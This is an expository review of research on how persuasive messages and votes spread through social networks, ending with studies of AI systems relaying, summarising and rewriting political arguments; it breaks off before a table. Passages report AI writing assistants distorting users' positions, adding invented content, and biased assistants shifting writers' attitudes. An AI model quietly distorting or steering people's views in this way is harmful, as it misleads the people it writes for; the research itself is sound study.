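The estimate of 280,000 votes is much less certain than the experiment's size suggests. To see how large an effect could arise by chance, the researchers kept the network and everyone's behaviour fixed, then repeatedly reshuffled who was recorded as receiving each message. In 95% of these shuffles, the apparent effect per close friend on voting was between −0.181 and 0.174 percentage points. The actual estimate, 0.224, is only slightly outside this range. If it is subject to similar random error, the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.05 to 0.40.

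The voting result in the table should also be read with caution. The effect of one close friend was 57% of the direct effect for voting, but only about 5% for the two online actions. Perhaps this is because people vote together but look up polling places alone, but chance may also have inflated the voting estimate. The definition of a close friend could have inflated it further, because it covers the same two tenths of friendships in which the effect on voting could be distinguished from chance. The researchers describe the cutoff as arbitrary.

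It is also hard to tell how much of the influence came from conversation. Someone who clicked "I Voted" could appear in the pictures that Facebook showed their friends, so some of the influence may have come through the website. But Facebook chose those pictures at random from the friends who had clicked, and only close friends seemed to affect turnout. Bond and colleagues think face-to-face contact plausibly explains at least part of the effect.

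Finally, the experiment is weak evidence about people who receive a message only through others. About 98% of users saw the message with pictures, so nearly everyone counted in the indirect effect had probably seen it too. The researchers were in effect comparing people whose ten close friends had all seen the message with people who had only nine close friends out of ten who had seen it. They calculated the total effect by multiplying the effect of one friend by the number of friends, which assumes that the first friend to see the message matters as much as the tenth.

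### Why voting may spread more easily than opinions

None of these field experiments tested whether the people reached indirectly changed their minds about a candidate or policy. A prompt to vote would probably spread more easily than an argument for the driving charge.

A prompt to vote, such as "Are you voting today?", is hard to garble because it contains no figures or reasoning. People passing on the argument for the charge have to remember its figures and reconstruct its reasoning.

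People can also get others to vote without mentioning the message. If a text reminds a young man to vote, his mother may see him leaving and decide to come along. In a Danish survey of more than 4,000 voters that Bhatti and colleagues describe, about 60% had gone to the polling station with another voter. Of these, 81% went with a family member they lived with and only 5% with one who lived elsewhere. This could explain why the effect reached parents at home but not parents living apart. A change of opinion isn't visible in this way, so the woman has to talk about the charge before anyone can know she supports it.

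Most people also already believe that voting is good. Bhatti and colleagues designed their text messages to remind people who were already convinced, and housemates who need reminding probably don't need to be persuaded as well. A driving charge, by contrast, has opponents, and many people would rather avoid the subject than start a disagreement at dinner.

On the other hand, changing an opinion takes less effort than voting. A listener might readily agree that the charge sounds sensible, particularly if they had never thought about it. The laboratory discussions of partisan news show that opinions can spread through talk, but it is unclear how often they spread in conversations that nobody has arranged.

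Testing this properly would take a very large experiment. Suppose an argument raises support for the charge from 40% to 44% among people who read it, and 30% of that effect reaches one friend each, raising support among the friends by 1.2 points. With a standard statistical test, an 80% chance of detecting the direct effect would require roughly 2,400 people per group, but the same chance of detecting the indirect effect would require about 27,000. A study of a few thousand pairs that found nothing would therefore be weak evidence that opinions don't spread. This is also why Bhatti and colleagues struggled to establish that their effect was real.

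### Comparing households with chains

It is tempting to read Nickerson's 60% as a loss of 40% in persuasive force at one relay. But chain experiments measure how well a retelling persuades people who definitely receive it. The household experiments also count people who heard nothing, so their result combines two quantities:

share of the effect passed on = share of people who pass it on × relative force when they do.

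In the text-message experiments, about 30% of the effect reached the rest of the household. If only half of the young voters had mentioned the election or visibly gone to vote, those who did would have been 60% as persuasive as the original text. If only 30% had, they would have been as persuasive as the text. So the indirect effect in the field could be small even if a message lost almost none of its persuasive force with each retelling.

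This formula also leaves out cases where the message affects the second person without changing the first. The woman may have supported a driving charge for years and learn nothing from the chatbot, yet mention its argument to her friend, who then changes her mind. The indirect effect on the friend would be larger than the direct effect on the woman, which is zero.

The household estimates of 30% to 60% fall between the two extremes in the chain experiments, which were Carlson's economic news and Claidière and colleagues' reasoning problem. But they come from a much simpler message, so they are probably too high for most political arguments.

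### Can trust make up for poor wording?

A friend usually explains an argument less well than its author did. According to a summary of their work, Aarøe and Petersen found that when people recalled a frame inaccurately, the distorted version was less persuasive. But their participants wrote for strangers, and people may give a friend's words more weight. Suppose the woman's version of the argument would be 60% as persuasive as the chatbot's if both came from a stranger. If her friend gives the woman's word twice as much weight as the chatbot's, the retelling is

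0.6 × 2 = 1.2

times as persuasive as the original. If she gives it only one and a half times as much weight, it is 0.9 times as persuasive.

There are good reasons to think trust could have this effect. Bhatti and colleagues note that people receive more appeals than they can deal with, and may save effort by paying attention to those from people they already trust. A friend also knows which of the four reasons will matter to the listener. The woman can leave out the figure from another city and talk about the bus her friend takes to work, so a low-fidelity retelling might suit its audience better than the original.

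The field experiments provide only indirect evidence that trust matters. In the Facebook experiment, close friends affected turnout but other friends apparently didn't, as we would expect if trust mattered. But close friends also see each other more, and some probably live and vote together. Parents who live elsewhere presumably still trust their children, yet Bhatti and colleagues found no evidence that text messages sent to the children affected these parents. For voting, regular contact may matter more than trust. To separate the two, a researcher could give people the same retelling and randomly vary whether it seemed to come from a friend or a stranger.

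Relationships could also work against a message. Sociologists use "embeddedness" to describe how people's existing relationships shape what they do. *Framing Effects in Informal Communication Networks and the Problem of Embeddedness* (2026) raises this problem for framing, which means presenting an issue in a way that emphasises a particular aspect of it. Experts often recommend framing to build consensus on issues such as climate change, based on research into which messages work across many audiences.

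A frame that works on isolated survey participants could work differently among people who know each other. For example, an argument about children's health might persuade most people who read it alone. But if the colleague's closest friends are delivery drivers who would pay the charge every day, he may hear their objections as soon as he repeats it. He might then drop the argument, or keep believing it and say nothing. Either way, the argument would spread no further, however well the woman's friend had explained it.

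## Does it matter whether people retell a message or forward it?

If the woman's friend had forwarded a screenshot of the chatbot's answer instead of explaining the argument, her colleague would have received all four reasons and the figure intact. Acerbi points out that people can share something online without remembering it, rephrasing it or even understanding it.

Forwarding avoids most of the losses that transmission chains measure. The mix of messages in circulation still changes, because people forward some and ignore others. In the terms of the Price equation, transformation is close to zero and nearly all the change comes from selection. The content people remember best may differ from the content they most want to be seen sharing.

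### The same stories, retold and shared

Acerbi used the same three stories in two experiments to compare retelling with sharing. The first was the chain experiment described earlier, in which half the chains for each story started from a neutral version and half from one with a negative, threatening or disgusting detail. In the second, 1,200 people read one version of each story and said whether they would share it. Half imagined posting it anonymously on a large site such as Reddit, and the rest imagined sharing it with friends.

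People who retold the stories kept more of the negative and threatening versions than of the neutral ones, but the disgusting detail made no clear difference to how much they kept. In the sharing experiment, only negativity increased the odds of sharing, by a factor of about 1.9 for anonymous posts and 1.8 among friends. The disgusting detail lowered the odds of anonymous sharing by about 31%.

Threat seemed to help retelling but not sharing, though the retelling result depends on how the retellings are scored. Acerbi's main analysis counted every item in the story, on the assumption that one striking detail makes the rest more memorable. When he counted only the detail that differed between the versions, threat no longer had an advantage, but disgust did.

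| Detail added | Retelling, whole story | Retelling, that detail only | Sharing anonymously | Sharing with friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Helped | Helped | Helped | Helped |
| Threatening | Helped | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Disgusting | No clear effect | Helped | Hurt | No clear effect |

Both ways of scoring are reasonable. A researcher should count everything to find out whether the whole case for a driving charge survives, but it makes more sense to count one frightening claim about fumes if the question is whether that claim survives.

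The experiment also can't rule out that threat makes people more likely to share a story. Acerbi's estimate for anonymous posts implies 26% higher odds of sharing, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% lower to 81% higher. Negativity may have had the largest effect only because the two versions of the negative story differed more than the two versions of each other story, as people's ratings suggest.

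Earlier experiments on urban legends also gave mixed results. Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn found that people remembered social information better than survival information, but were no more likely to choose to read it or pass it on. Eriksson and Coultas found that people were more likely to choose to read, remember and pass on disgusting content. Acerbi tentatively suggests that content biases are stronger when people retell a message than when they share it, so online sharing could be less biased than conversation.

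People weren't keen to share any of these stories. Even when a researcher asked them directly, they said yes to posting anonymously 27% of the time and to sharing with friends 18% of the time.

### Most forwarding soon stops

Researchers call the tree of shares that grows from one post a cascade. According to the survey *Online Social Network Analysis* (2015), Goel and others found in 2012, as did several other groups, that most cascades are shallow and shaped like a star, with many people sharing directly from one source and few people resharing from them. *Social Contagion* (2012) describes similar results outside social media. Email forwarding chains within an organisation ended after surprisingly few steps, and most chains of product recommendations ended after one or two.

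Selection has little effect in shallow cascades, but in the rare deep ones a small advantage adds up. Suppose two versions of the argument for the driving charge start out equally common, and people share one of them 10% more often at every step. That version makes up 52% of new copies after one step, 55% after two and 72% after ten.

### How copied texts change

Copying can also introduce changes. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) traces 4,087 widely copied texts, or memes, through Facebook posts from 2009 to 2011, when the site had no share button and people had to copy and paste. People had posted these memes more than 460 million times in total.

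One meme began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked people who agreed to post it as their status. About 11% of copies introduced a change. At that rate, a text has a 56% chance of staying identical through five copies and a 31% chance through ten. People mostly changed the beginning or end. On average, a four-word sequence from the middle of a meme's most popular version appeared in 70% of its other versions, compared with 50% for the last four words.

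Some versions became far more popular than others, but they weren't necessarily catchier. Adamic and colleagues reproduced the pattern with the Yule process, a model in which every copy is equally likely to be copied again and a fixed share of copies contain a change. Versions that appear early tend to become more popular because they have longer to multiply. When changes are rare, the model predicts that about one version in 100 will reach at least 100 copies and one in 1,000 at least 1,000, even though all are equally catchy. People also changed popular versions of the real memes as often as rare ones, so there was no sign that the memes were settling on a best version.

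Some versions were also copied more than others. Versions containing "paste if you agree" had 2.8 times as many copies, on average, as versions of the same meme without it. Versions that challenged the reader, such as "95% of you won't copy this, but the 5% who care will", averaged 11 copies, compared with 7 for all versions. Slightly shorter versions also had more copies. Some of these differences may be due to age, because a phrase that was in a meme from the start had longer to spread. If the phrases did help, they got people to copy the text without giving them a reason to believe it.

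Selection also favoured different versions among different people. The original health care meme supported President Obama's reforms and spread mainly among liberals. Other people then kept the opening words but rewrote the ending to oppose the reforms. Their version, "No one should die because Obamacare rations their healthcare", spread mainly among conservatives. In the same way, people could turn a catchy slogan for the driving charge into a slogan against it.

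*The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) notes that people can now share a post without copying and pasting it. Such changes are therefore probably less common now. Sharing produces no accidental variants, so selection can act only on the versions that people deliberately write.

### Do people share moral and emotional wording more?

In 2017, William Brady, Jay Van Bavel and others reported that tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change got about 20% more retweets for each additional moral-emotional word, such as "kill" or "compassion". They called this effect "moral contagion".

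Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, tried the same method on six other sets of tweets. They found the effect in only two, about COVID-19 and the Mueller report. When they adjusted for differences such as the number of followers, the effect disappeared for COVID-19. They also counted how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. Tweets with more of these letters were shared more in four of the six sets, and in five sets the letter count predicted sharing better than the number of moral-emotional words did. It is implausible that people share tweets because of these letters, so a correlation in a large set of social media posts is weak evidence of a cause.

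The average correlation has held up since then but is smaller than the first estimate. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) repeated the study on 849,266 tweets, using an analysis registered in advance, and found 15% more sharing per word. They also combined 27 studies from five laboratories and found a 12% increase (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). Registering the analysis prevents researchers from choosing whichever method gives the best result, but it doesn't rule out that people with enthusiastic followers happen to use more moral language.

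Experiments can address that problem. Brady and Van Bavel (2025) used them and found that moral-emotional wording affects whether people intend to share a message. They also found that people who shared such messages seemed more loyal to their own party, but their political opponents saw them as less open-minded and less worth talking to. Moral language could therefore help an argument spread among supporters while making it harder for them to persuade anyone else.

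The size of the effect is much less certain, because it depends on how researchers measure moral content. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025), an early report on an unfinished project, reanalysed the nine sets of tweets from the 2017 study and from Burton and colleagues. Moral content, as judged by a language model, was associated with significantly more sharing in seven of the nine. For gun control, the estimate changed from 2% fewer retweets with a word list to 3.7 times as many with the model. The model matched human judgements only slightly more often than the word lists did (72% compared with 68% to 70%), so greater accuracy probably can't explain such a large change. The two estimates may be in different units, since word lists count individual words and the model classifies whole posts.

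Mentioning political opponents may matter more for sharing than moral language. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* analysed 2.7 million posts by politicians and news outlets and found that posts that mentioned political opponents were shared more. The increase was 4.8 times as large as the increase for negative wording and 6.7 times as large as that for moral-emotional wording.

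A message's subject also affects how widely it spreads. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* found that moral-emotional posts spread widely on Chinese social media when the issue was individuals' behaviour, but the effect weakened or reversed for structural governance questions. A driving charge is probably closer to a governance question.

### Being shared and changing minds

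A message that people share more doesn't necessarily persuade them. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that most studies test how much a message changes the people who see it, although its total effect also depends on how many people see it. Marketers have tended to make the opposite mistake. In *Valuable Virality*, Akpinar and Berger (2017) say companies increasingly judge advertisements by how often people share them, and ask what makes sharing valuable to the brand.

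Fu, Lyu and Mi (2022) make the most direct comparison in *Collective Value Promotes the Willingness to Share Provaccination Messages on Social Media*. They wrote messages about the benefits of vaccination for either the reader or society and tested them on Chinese adults. One group of 213 people rated how likely they were to get a flu vaccine, and a separate group of 171 rated how willing they were to share the message. The averages below are on five-point scales.

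| Message | Intention to vaccinate | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 3.35 | Not applicable |
| Benefits to the reader | 4.03 | 3.60 |
| Benefits to society | 3.74 | 4.00 |

People preferred to share the message about society, apparently because they felt more responsible for spreading it, but it was less persuasive than the message about personal benefits. Compared with no message, the message about society raised intentions by 0.39 points and the one about personal benefits raised them by 0.68. A version of the message about society that emphasised harms instead of benefits had no clear effect. If the message about society affects everyone who sees it in the same way, it would have to reach about 1.7 times as many people to have the same total effect as the one about personal benefits. We can't tell from the ratings whether it would, and both experiments were small.

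*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages about the consequences of climate change increased willingness to share climate information most, with 12.1% more sharing than in the control group. Other interventions changed views more. Making climate change feel closer raised belief in it by 2.3 points out of 100, and writing a letter to a future generation raised support for climate policies by 2.6 points.

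The gloomy messages even reduced policy support among people with low to moderate belief in climate change, while making many sceptics more willing to share a fact about eating less meat and dairy. Everyone was deciding whether to share that same fact, so the experiment shows that alarming people can make them want to share something. It doesn't show that they would share the alarming message itself.

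Observational evidence from petitions supports the same conclusion. *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media* (Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.3 million posts linking to 24,785 petitions. Petitions whose posts expressed one standard deviation more outrage had about 10% more reposts but no more signatures. Language about helping others was associated with 16% more signatures but no clear increase in reposts. Among petitions with similar numbers of likes and reposts, those with more outraged posts had fewer signatures. Outrage may put people off signing, or the causes that make people angriest may differ in other ways. Signatures are also an imperfect measure of persuasion, since many signers probably already agreed with the petition.

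Harsh wording can make a claim less convincing. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 5,121 people in five European countries. The researchers added seven rhetorical techniques to true and false claims about climate change. Overall, the techniques reduced agreement, mainly with the true claims. Name-calling and phrases that shut down discussion, such as "It's that simple," reduced agreement with both true and false claims. So a post that attacks opponents of the driving charge might get more shares but win over fewer readers.

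People who see a shared message may also need less persuading. *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising* found that people mostly share what fits their beliefs. Since friends tend to think alike, a widely shared argument for the charge might mostly reach people who already support it.

### When messages degrade and when catchier versions win

Messages degrade most when people retell them from memory and each listener has only one source, as in most conversations about the driving charge.

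Catchier versions of a message can take over only if several versions are circulating, people copy them accurately enough to preserve what makes them catchy, and there are enough rounds of sharing for a small advantage to build up. Old Facebook memes met all three conditions. The share button made copying more accurate but removed a source of new versions, and most chains of sharing end too soon for catchier versions to become much more common.

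But selection can continue from one cascade to the next if the people who write posts imitate the ones that did well. A campaigner could try 20 posts about the charge, keep the two that people shared most, and write 20 more like them. An AI system trained to win audiences could do the same much faster. The posts would become more persuasive only if the campaigner also checked whether they changed readers' minds.

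Some people may also forward a message that others then retell. The colleague might see an angry post about the charge because thousands of people shared it, then remember only who was to blame when retelling it at dinner.

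## What changes when AI systems do some of the relaying?

The woman's friend might use another AI system to relay the chatbot's answer. She could paste the answer in and ask for a summary to send on, or type in the two reasons she remembers and have a writing assistant turn them into a message for her colleague.

AI relaying resembles both copying and retelling. Unlike the friend who forgot the figure from another city, the system has the full text available as it writes. But it still writes a new version, which may leave out the figure or add reasons that nobody gave it. The result depends on how developers trained the system and what the user asks for.

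### Chains made only of AI systems

In an early test, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023, *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*) gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT stories from five earlier experiments with people. They told it to shorten each story, then to shorten its own summary, for three steps in all. ChatGPT showed much the same content biases as people. It kept more of the social, negative and threatening details than of the others, and more of those that fitted gender stereotypes. In one story, a man took an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft. ChatGPT mostly gave such ambiguous details a negative meaning, as people had.

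People had favoured the stereotypical details only later in the chain, but ChatGPT favoured them from the first summary. Acerbi and Stubbersfield point out that people's biases can arise in attention, memory or transmission, while a model's biases have to come from its training. Developers now train models differently, so these results are mainly of historical interest, but they do show that an AI system can favour alarming content when it relays a message.

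Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, used much longer chains to look for attractors. They started from 20 texts written by people and ran 50 relays with each of six models. Depending on the chain, the model had to rephrase each text it received without changing the meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. They tracked toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

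To locate an attractor, they fitted a line that predicts a property of the last text from the same property of the first:

final value = I + s × initial value.

A text that starts at I / (1 − s) ends where it began, so this is the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. Suppose reading difficulty is measured in years of schooling, with I = 6 and s = 0.4. The attractor is then at 10 years, and a text that starts at 15 ends at 12, which is 60% closer to the attractor.

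Toxicity had the strongest attractor and quickly fell almost to zero. Positivity changed little when the models only rephrased texts, but more when they had greater freedom. Attraction was generally strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. The changes also differed between models. For example, texts grew shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini. The result of a single relay sometimes poorly predicted what happened over the rest of the chain. When the models took inspiration from texts, Mistral-7B at first produced less toxic texts than Llama3-8B, but after nine relays its texts were more toxic.

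This measure of strength shows how little the starting text affects the final texts, not how similar the final texts are to each other. If a model always wrote something unrelated to the original, s would be close to zero and the attractor would count as very strong, even if the final texts had nothing in common. This may partly explain why continuing a text seemed to produce such strong attraction, but it can't explain the result for toxicity, where the final texts did cluster near zero toxicity.

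The wording of the friend's request about the driving charge could therefore matter a lot. If she asks for a paraphrase, she should get roughly the argument she supplied, but if she asks for a new article inspired by it, the model's own tendencies will have more influence on what her colleague reads.

### A hundred relays

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran each text through 100 chains of 100 relays, using Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each relay, the model received only the previous version and an instruction to share its important parts with the next AI agent. After the last relay, they instead asked the model to share the information with a human reader.

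The fidelity test used a 195-word news article about a city spending $4.7 million on its libraries. On average, 8.8 of the article's 26 pieces of information (34%) survived. About two-thirds had disappeared after 20 relays, and little changed afterwards. A steady loss would have left about 81% at that point. The city's name always survived, while quotations and expressions of uncertainty usually disappeared within a few relays. The text shrank to about 50 words, and asking for a version for people did not restore any of the lost information.

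Even so, these chains preserved facts better than the conversations about triclosan that Moussaïd and colleagues studied. The people in that study spoke from memory, while the model could read the previous version.

The AI chains also removed most of the differences in certainty. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". The versions' assertiveness scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. Cautious versions became more assertive and exaggerated ones less so, and the range shrank by 87.5%. As with the spoken forecasts in Graeber and colleagues' experiments, the audience loses a way to tell a well-supported claim from a guess.

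Disagreement tended to disappear too. One text described three views on data privacy. Its final versions kept an average of 0.9 of these views, and only 59% still mentioned trade-offs. Later versions tended to list principles or factors instead of saying that some people argue one thing and others another, but they did not clearly take a side.

Strong emotion faded as posts were relayed. An ecstatic post about a new job fell from 6.8 to 3.7 on a seven-point intensity scale, while a moderately excited one fell only from 4.0 to 3.2. The type of emotion could last longer than its intensity. In a separate test, 94% of angry posts and 96% of anxious ones kept their main emotion after 100 relays, but only 4% of disgusted ones did. The instruction to write for a human reader then had a larger effect on anxiety than all 100 relays, cutting the anxious share from 96% to 27%, with most of the rest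 becoming hopeful.

### Do better arguments survive better?

Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested whether strong arguments outlast weak ones. One text contained four arguments about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes. The researchers classed those about housing costs and neighbourhood character as strong, and those about carbon emissions and local democracy as weak. Another text contained two strong and two weak arguments about whether a university should host a controversial speaker.

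When all four arguments were in the same text, the final versions contained 25% of the strong arguments' key terms and 14% of the weak ones'. When each argument had its own chain, strong housing arguments had an advantage of only 4 percentage points, and strong arguments about the speaker had none. Arguments for and against each proposal survived about equally well.

A weak argument for the driving charge might therefore survive if it is the only one, but be dropped from the summary if the original text also contains a better one. This would make some AI summaries more persuasive than summaries made by cutting arguments at random. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from only eight arguments. The strong ones also came first and third in each text, so their position may have helped them survive. Matching key terms is also a crude test of whether an argument survived. The free-speech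 argument seemed to survive better alongside the others than alone, perhaps because any summary of that debate is likely to mention free expression.

### What human readers made of the results

About 200 people per topic then read either an original text or the version for people at the end of a chain. Those who read the final version of the library article answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for those who read the original. But readers often judged the AI versions more favourably. The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales.

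| Text and question | Original | After 100 AI relays |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious text on sweeteners: convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 |
| Cautious text: would use sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 |
| Cautious text: would share it | 3.19 | 4.20 |
| Assertive text on sweeteners: convincing | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Assertive text: would use sweeteners | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Assertive text: would share it | 3.10 | 3.65 |
| Controversial speaker: support for hosting | 4.84 | 4.71 |
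| Controversial speaker: confidence in own view | 5.31 | 4.61 |

People found the AI versions about sweeteners more convincing and were more willing to share them, but they were no more willing to use sweeteners. Support for hosting the speaker and for the library project didn't change significantly either.

We can't tell much from these results about whether the texts kept their persuasive force. Every group read a text, so we don't know whether the originals persuaded anyone. The text about the speaker gave arguments on both sides, so it had no overall direction to lose. With about 100 people in each group, the comparison was likely to detect a difference only if it was about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which would be large for a single short text.

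*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 participants saw mock search results on publicly debated topics. Some also saw an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms, while others saw no AI text. People who saw a summary shifted their attitudes, intentions and support for policies towards its position. This shows that a one-sided AI summary can persuade people, but not how much of a source's persuasive force a summary keeps, because the experiment compared seeing a summary with seeing none, not with reading a source.

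### Why might AI relays calm a message that people make more alarming?

The conversations about triclosan became more alarming from one person to the next, while Gemini muted strong emotion. This difference between people and AI systems isn't a general rule, because early ChatGPT favored threats and bad news.

Some of the apparent conflict may come from measuring different things. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which details survived, while Ghafouri and Ferrara measured the tone of the text. A single summary could fit both findings if it kept the claim that traffic fumes harm children, dropped the reassuring context, and stated the claim in flat language. A reader might find its tone calm but still be worried by it.

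Instructions matter too. The shift from anxiety to hope happened when the model was told to write for a person. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025), AI agents repeatedly rewrote news while playing 21 different characters. Politically biased characters greatly distorted political news, sometimes turning it into propaganda, while characters with relevant expertise or professional norms kept the text more stable.

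Models also differ when they do the same job. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the models it tested changed the framing of a text in about 15% of summaries, but one small model did so in 34.5%. In product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which looks more like a tendency to make everything bland than a preference for good news. Training is one likely cause. Perez and colleagues compared models before and after they were fine-tuned to follow instructions, and found that fine-tuning seemed to strengthen the tendency towards low toxicity.

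The clearest evidence about ordinary use comes from *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), which covers 41,331 summaries by Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. The summaries were broadly accurate, less politically biased and expressed less negative emotion. So AI summaries probably make the news calmer by default, but someone who wants an angrier version can ask for one. A fairer comparison with people would give the triclosan articles to people and several models, with the same instructions, and measure the surviving facts and the tone.

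### Mixing people and AI systems

Most real chains will include both people and AI systems, and their order may matter. *Who Remembers What?* (Acharjee, Aich and colleagues, 2025) compared 700 five-step chains of people, AI systems or both, including some AI chains that combined different models. In chains with both people and AI systems, the results differed depending on the order. When a model refined a person's summary, the result tended to preserve meaning well, which suggests that models can improve on what people write.

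But a model that sees only the friend's summary can't reliably recover the figure she left out. It can clarify how her two remaining reasons support the charge, or guess at the missing evidence. A plausible guess could make the argument more persuasive but less faithful to the original. This is why Acharjee and colleagues also tracked how invented content accumulates along a chain. They measured meaning and accuracy, but not whether the final text would persuade anyone.

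People can also act as an anchor in a mixed group. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) studied three networks, each with 25 positions arranged in a grid. One contained only people, one only GPT-4o, and one both. In each of 25 rounds, the participant at each position chose a story from a neighbour and elaborated on it. The 879 people who took part each contributed once.

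Every network began with a story about a man called John who can't find his key because his cat is playing with it. John, the cat and the key lasted to the end only in the human network. GPT-4o's stories moved towards themes it often uses, with words such as "celestial" and "dreams". Stories in the AI-only network were the most varied at first but became less so, while those in the mixed network became more varied and overtook them by the end. The researchers think the mixed network became more varied because people kept parts of the original story while the AI systems added new material.

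This result suggests that adding AI systems to a network won't always make its messages more alike. But the instructions asked everyone to elaborate creatively, so it isn't evidence that GPT-4o would lose the subject of a political argument when summarising one. Participants could also choose which neighbour's story to use, so the outcome depended on which stories they picked as well as how they changed them. Neither this experiment nor Acharjee and colleagues' chains measured attitudes.

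### Writing through an AI assistant

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the case of the friend who sends her colleague a message written by AI. In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated how much they agreed with each of three political proposals, listed their reasons, and wrote a paragraph about each one. One of three AI models received the rating, the list or the paragraph, and wrote its own version. The participants then edited that version until they felt it reflected their opinion.

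Participants changed only 23% of the AI versions, and most of those edits were minor. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, often because they thought it expressed their opinion better. They can't have chosen it just to avoid work, since they had already written their own paragraph.

Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, they rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative, and their writers 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions. The writers also seemed more optimistic and less angry. An AI relay can therefore make a message sound calmer while making its political position seem stronger, so measuring only tone would miss part of the change.

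The AI versions were also more alike. AI assistance raised apparent confidence by about 18 points for writers whose own paragraphs seemed least confident (the bottom tenth), but by less than 3 points for those in the top tenth. This resembles the convergence in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, except that it took only one relay and confidence mostly rose. Someone reading the AI versions could easily and wrongly conclude that everyone in the community is sure of their opinions.

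Telling people about these distortions didn't reliably change how often they edited or preferred the AI version. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't clearly help either. Apparent extremity rose by 6.2 points with this instruction and 7.4 without it. Changing an AI relay's tone may therefore be easier than making it faithful. Generating several versions and using a trained model to pick the one closest to the writer's apparent position worked better, reducing the increase to 3.4 points, but fewer writers then preferred the AI version to their own (49% compared with 59%).

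### Are AI-assisted messages more persuasive?

To test persuasion, Röttger and colleagues recruited 7,996 more readers. Each reader rated their agreement with five proposals before and after reading a paragraph about each one. People wrote some of the paragraphs, and the rest were AI-assisted versions of the same opinions. The AI-assisted versions moved readers 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale towards the paragraph's position.

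This difference is small, about 0.05 standard deviations if readers' ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points. But it might be a large share of the effect a short paragraph can have. The AI versions were 28% more persuasive if the human paragraphs moved readers by 5 points, and 70% more persuasive if those paragraphs moved readers by only 2.

The AI version was 2.87 points more persuasive where the AI had changed readers' impression of the writer a lot, but not significantly more persuasive where it had changed that impression little. The pattern was similar in a separate experiment on trust. Each of 802 readers decided how much of 20 pence to give to a paragraph's author, knowing that the author would get three times that amount and could return some of it. Readers gave AI-assisted writers 1.56 pence more on average, and 2.49 pence more where the AI had changed their impression of the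 writer a lot.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that the added trust and persuasion come specifically from distortion. But they didn't randomly assign how much each paragraph was distorted, and they found that AI changed impressions most when the original writing was weak. The most distorted paragraphs may therefore be the ones with the most room for improvement. A clear paragraph should be more persuasive than a muddled one, whether or not it also makes the writer seem more extreme.

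For relayed persuasion, this could matter more than the average difference suggests. People's retellings are often poor because they have forgotten part of the argument, and a writing assistant helps most with weak texts. Suppose the friend's own version of the case for the driving charge would be 60% as persuasive as the chatbot's, and that an assistant raises this to 90%. If her colleague gives her word one and a half times as much weight as a chatbot's, the message is

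0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35

times as persuasive as the original, compared with 0.9 times without the assistant. The colleague hears from someone he trusts, in wording that she couldn't have produced. Röttger and colleagues' readers knew nothing about the writers, though, so the experiment doesn't show that trust and good wording combine in this way. A colleague who knows how she normally writes might also notice the change and trust the message less.

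The assistant can also influence the person passing on the message. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI system suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. The writers' attitudes shifted as a result. The issues included the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be able to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. So someone who uses an assistant to pass on a friend's argument could finish with a different opinion about it. The assistant would have influenced that person directly, even though the message began with someone else.

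### Persuasion among AI agents

AI agents can also persuade each other with no person in between. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations of this. The researchers placed 18 to 42 agents in networks copied from Twitter, without the original users' identities or posts. In some runs, one agent had instructions to argue for a policy, and in others a second agent argued against it. Over ten rounds, the remaining agents read a feed and could post, comment, repost, like or do nothing. After each round, the researchers measured each agent's position from the probabilities it gave to seven possible answers.

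They logged who wrote every message and how it reached each agent, so they could separate the messages a persuader sent directly from those another agent had reposted, quoted or reworded. For runs with two persuaders, the table shows how many points on a 100-point scale an agent's position typically moved towards the persuader for each additional message it saw.

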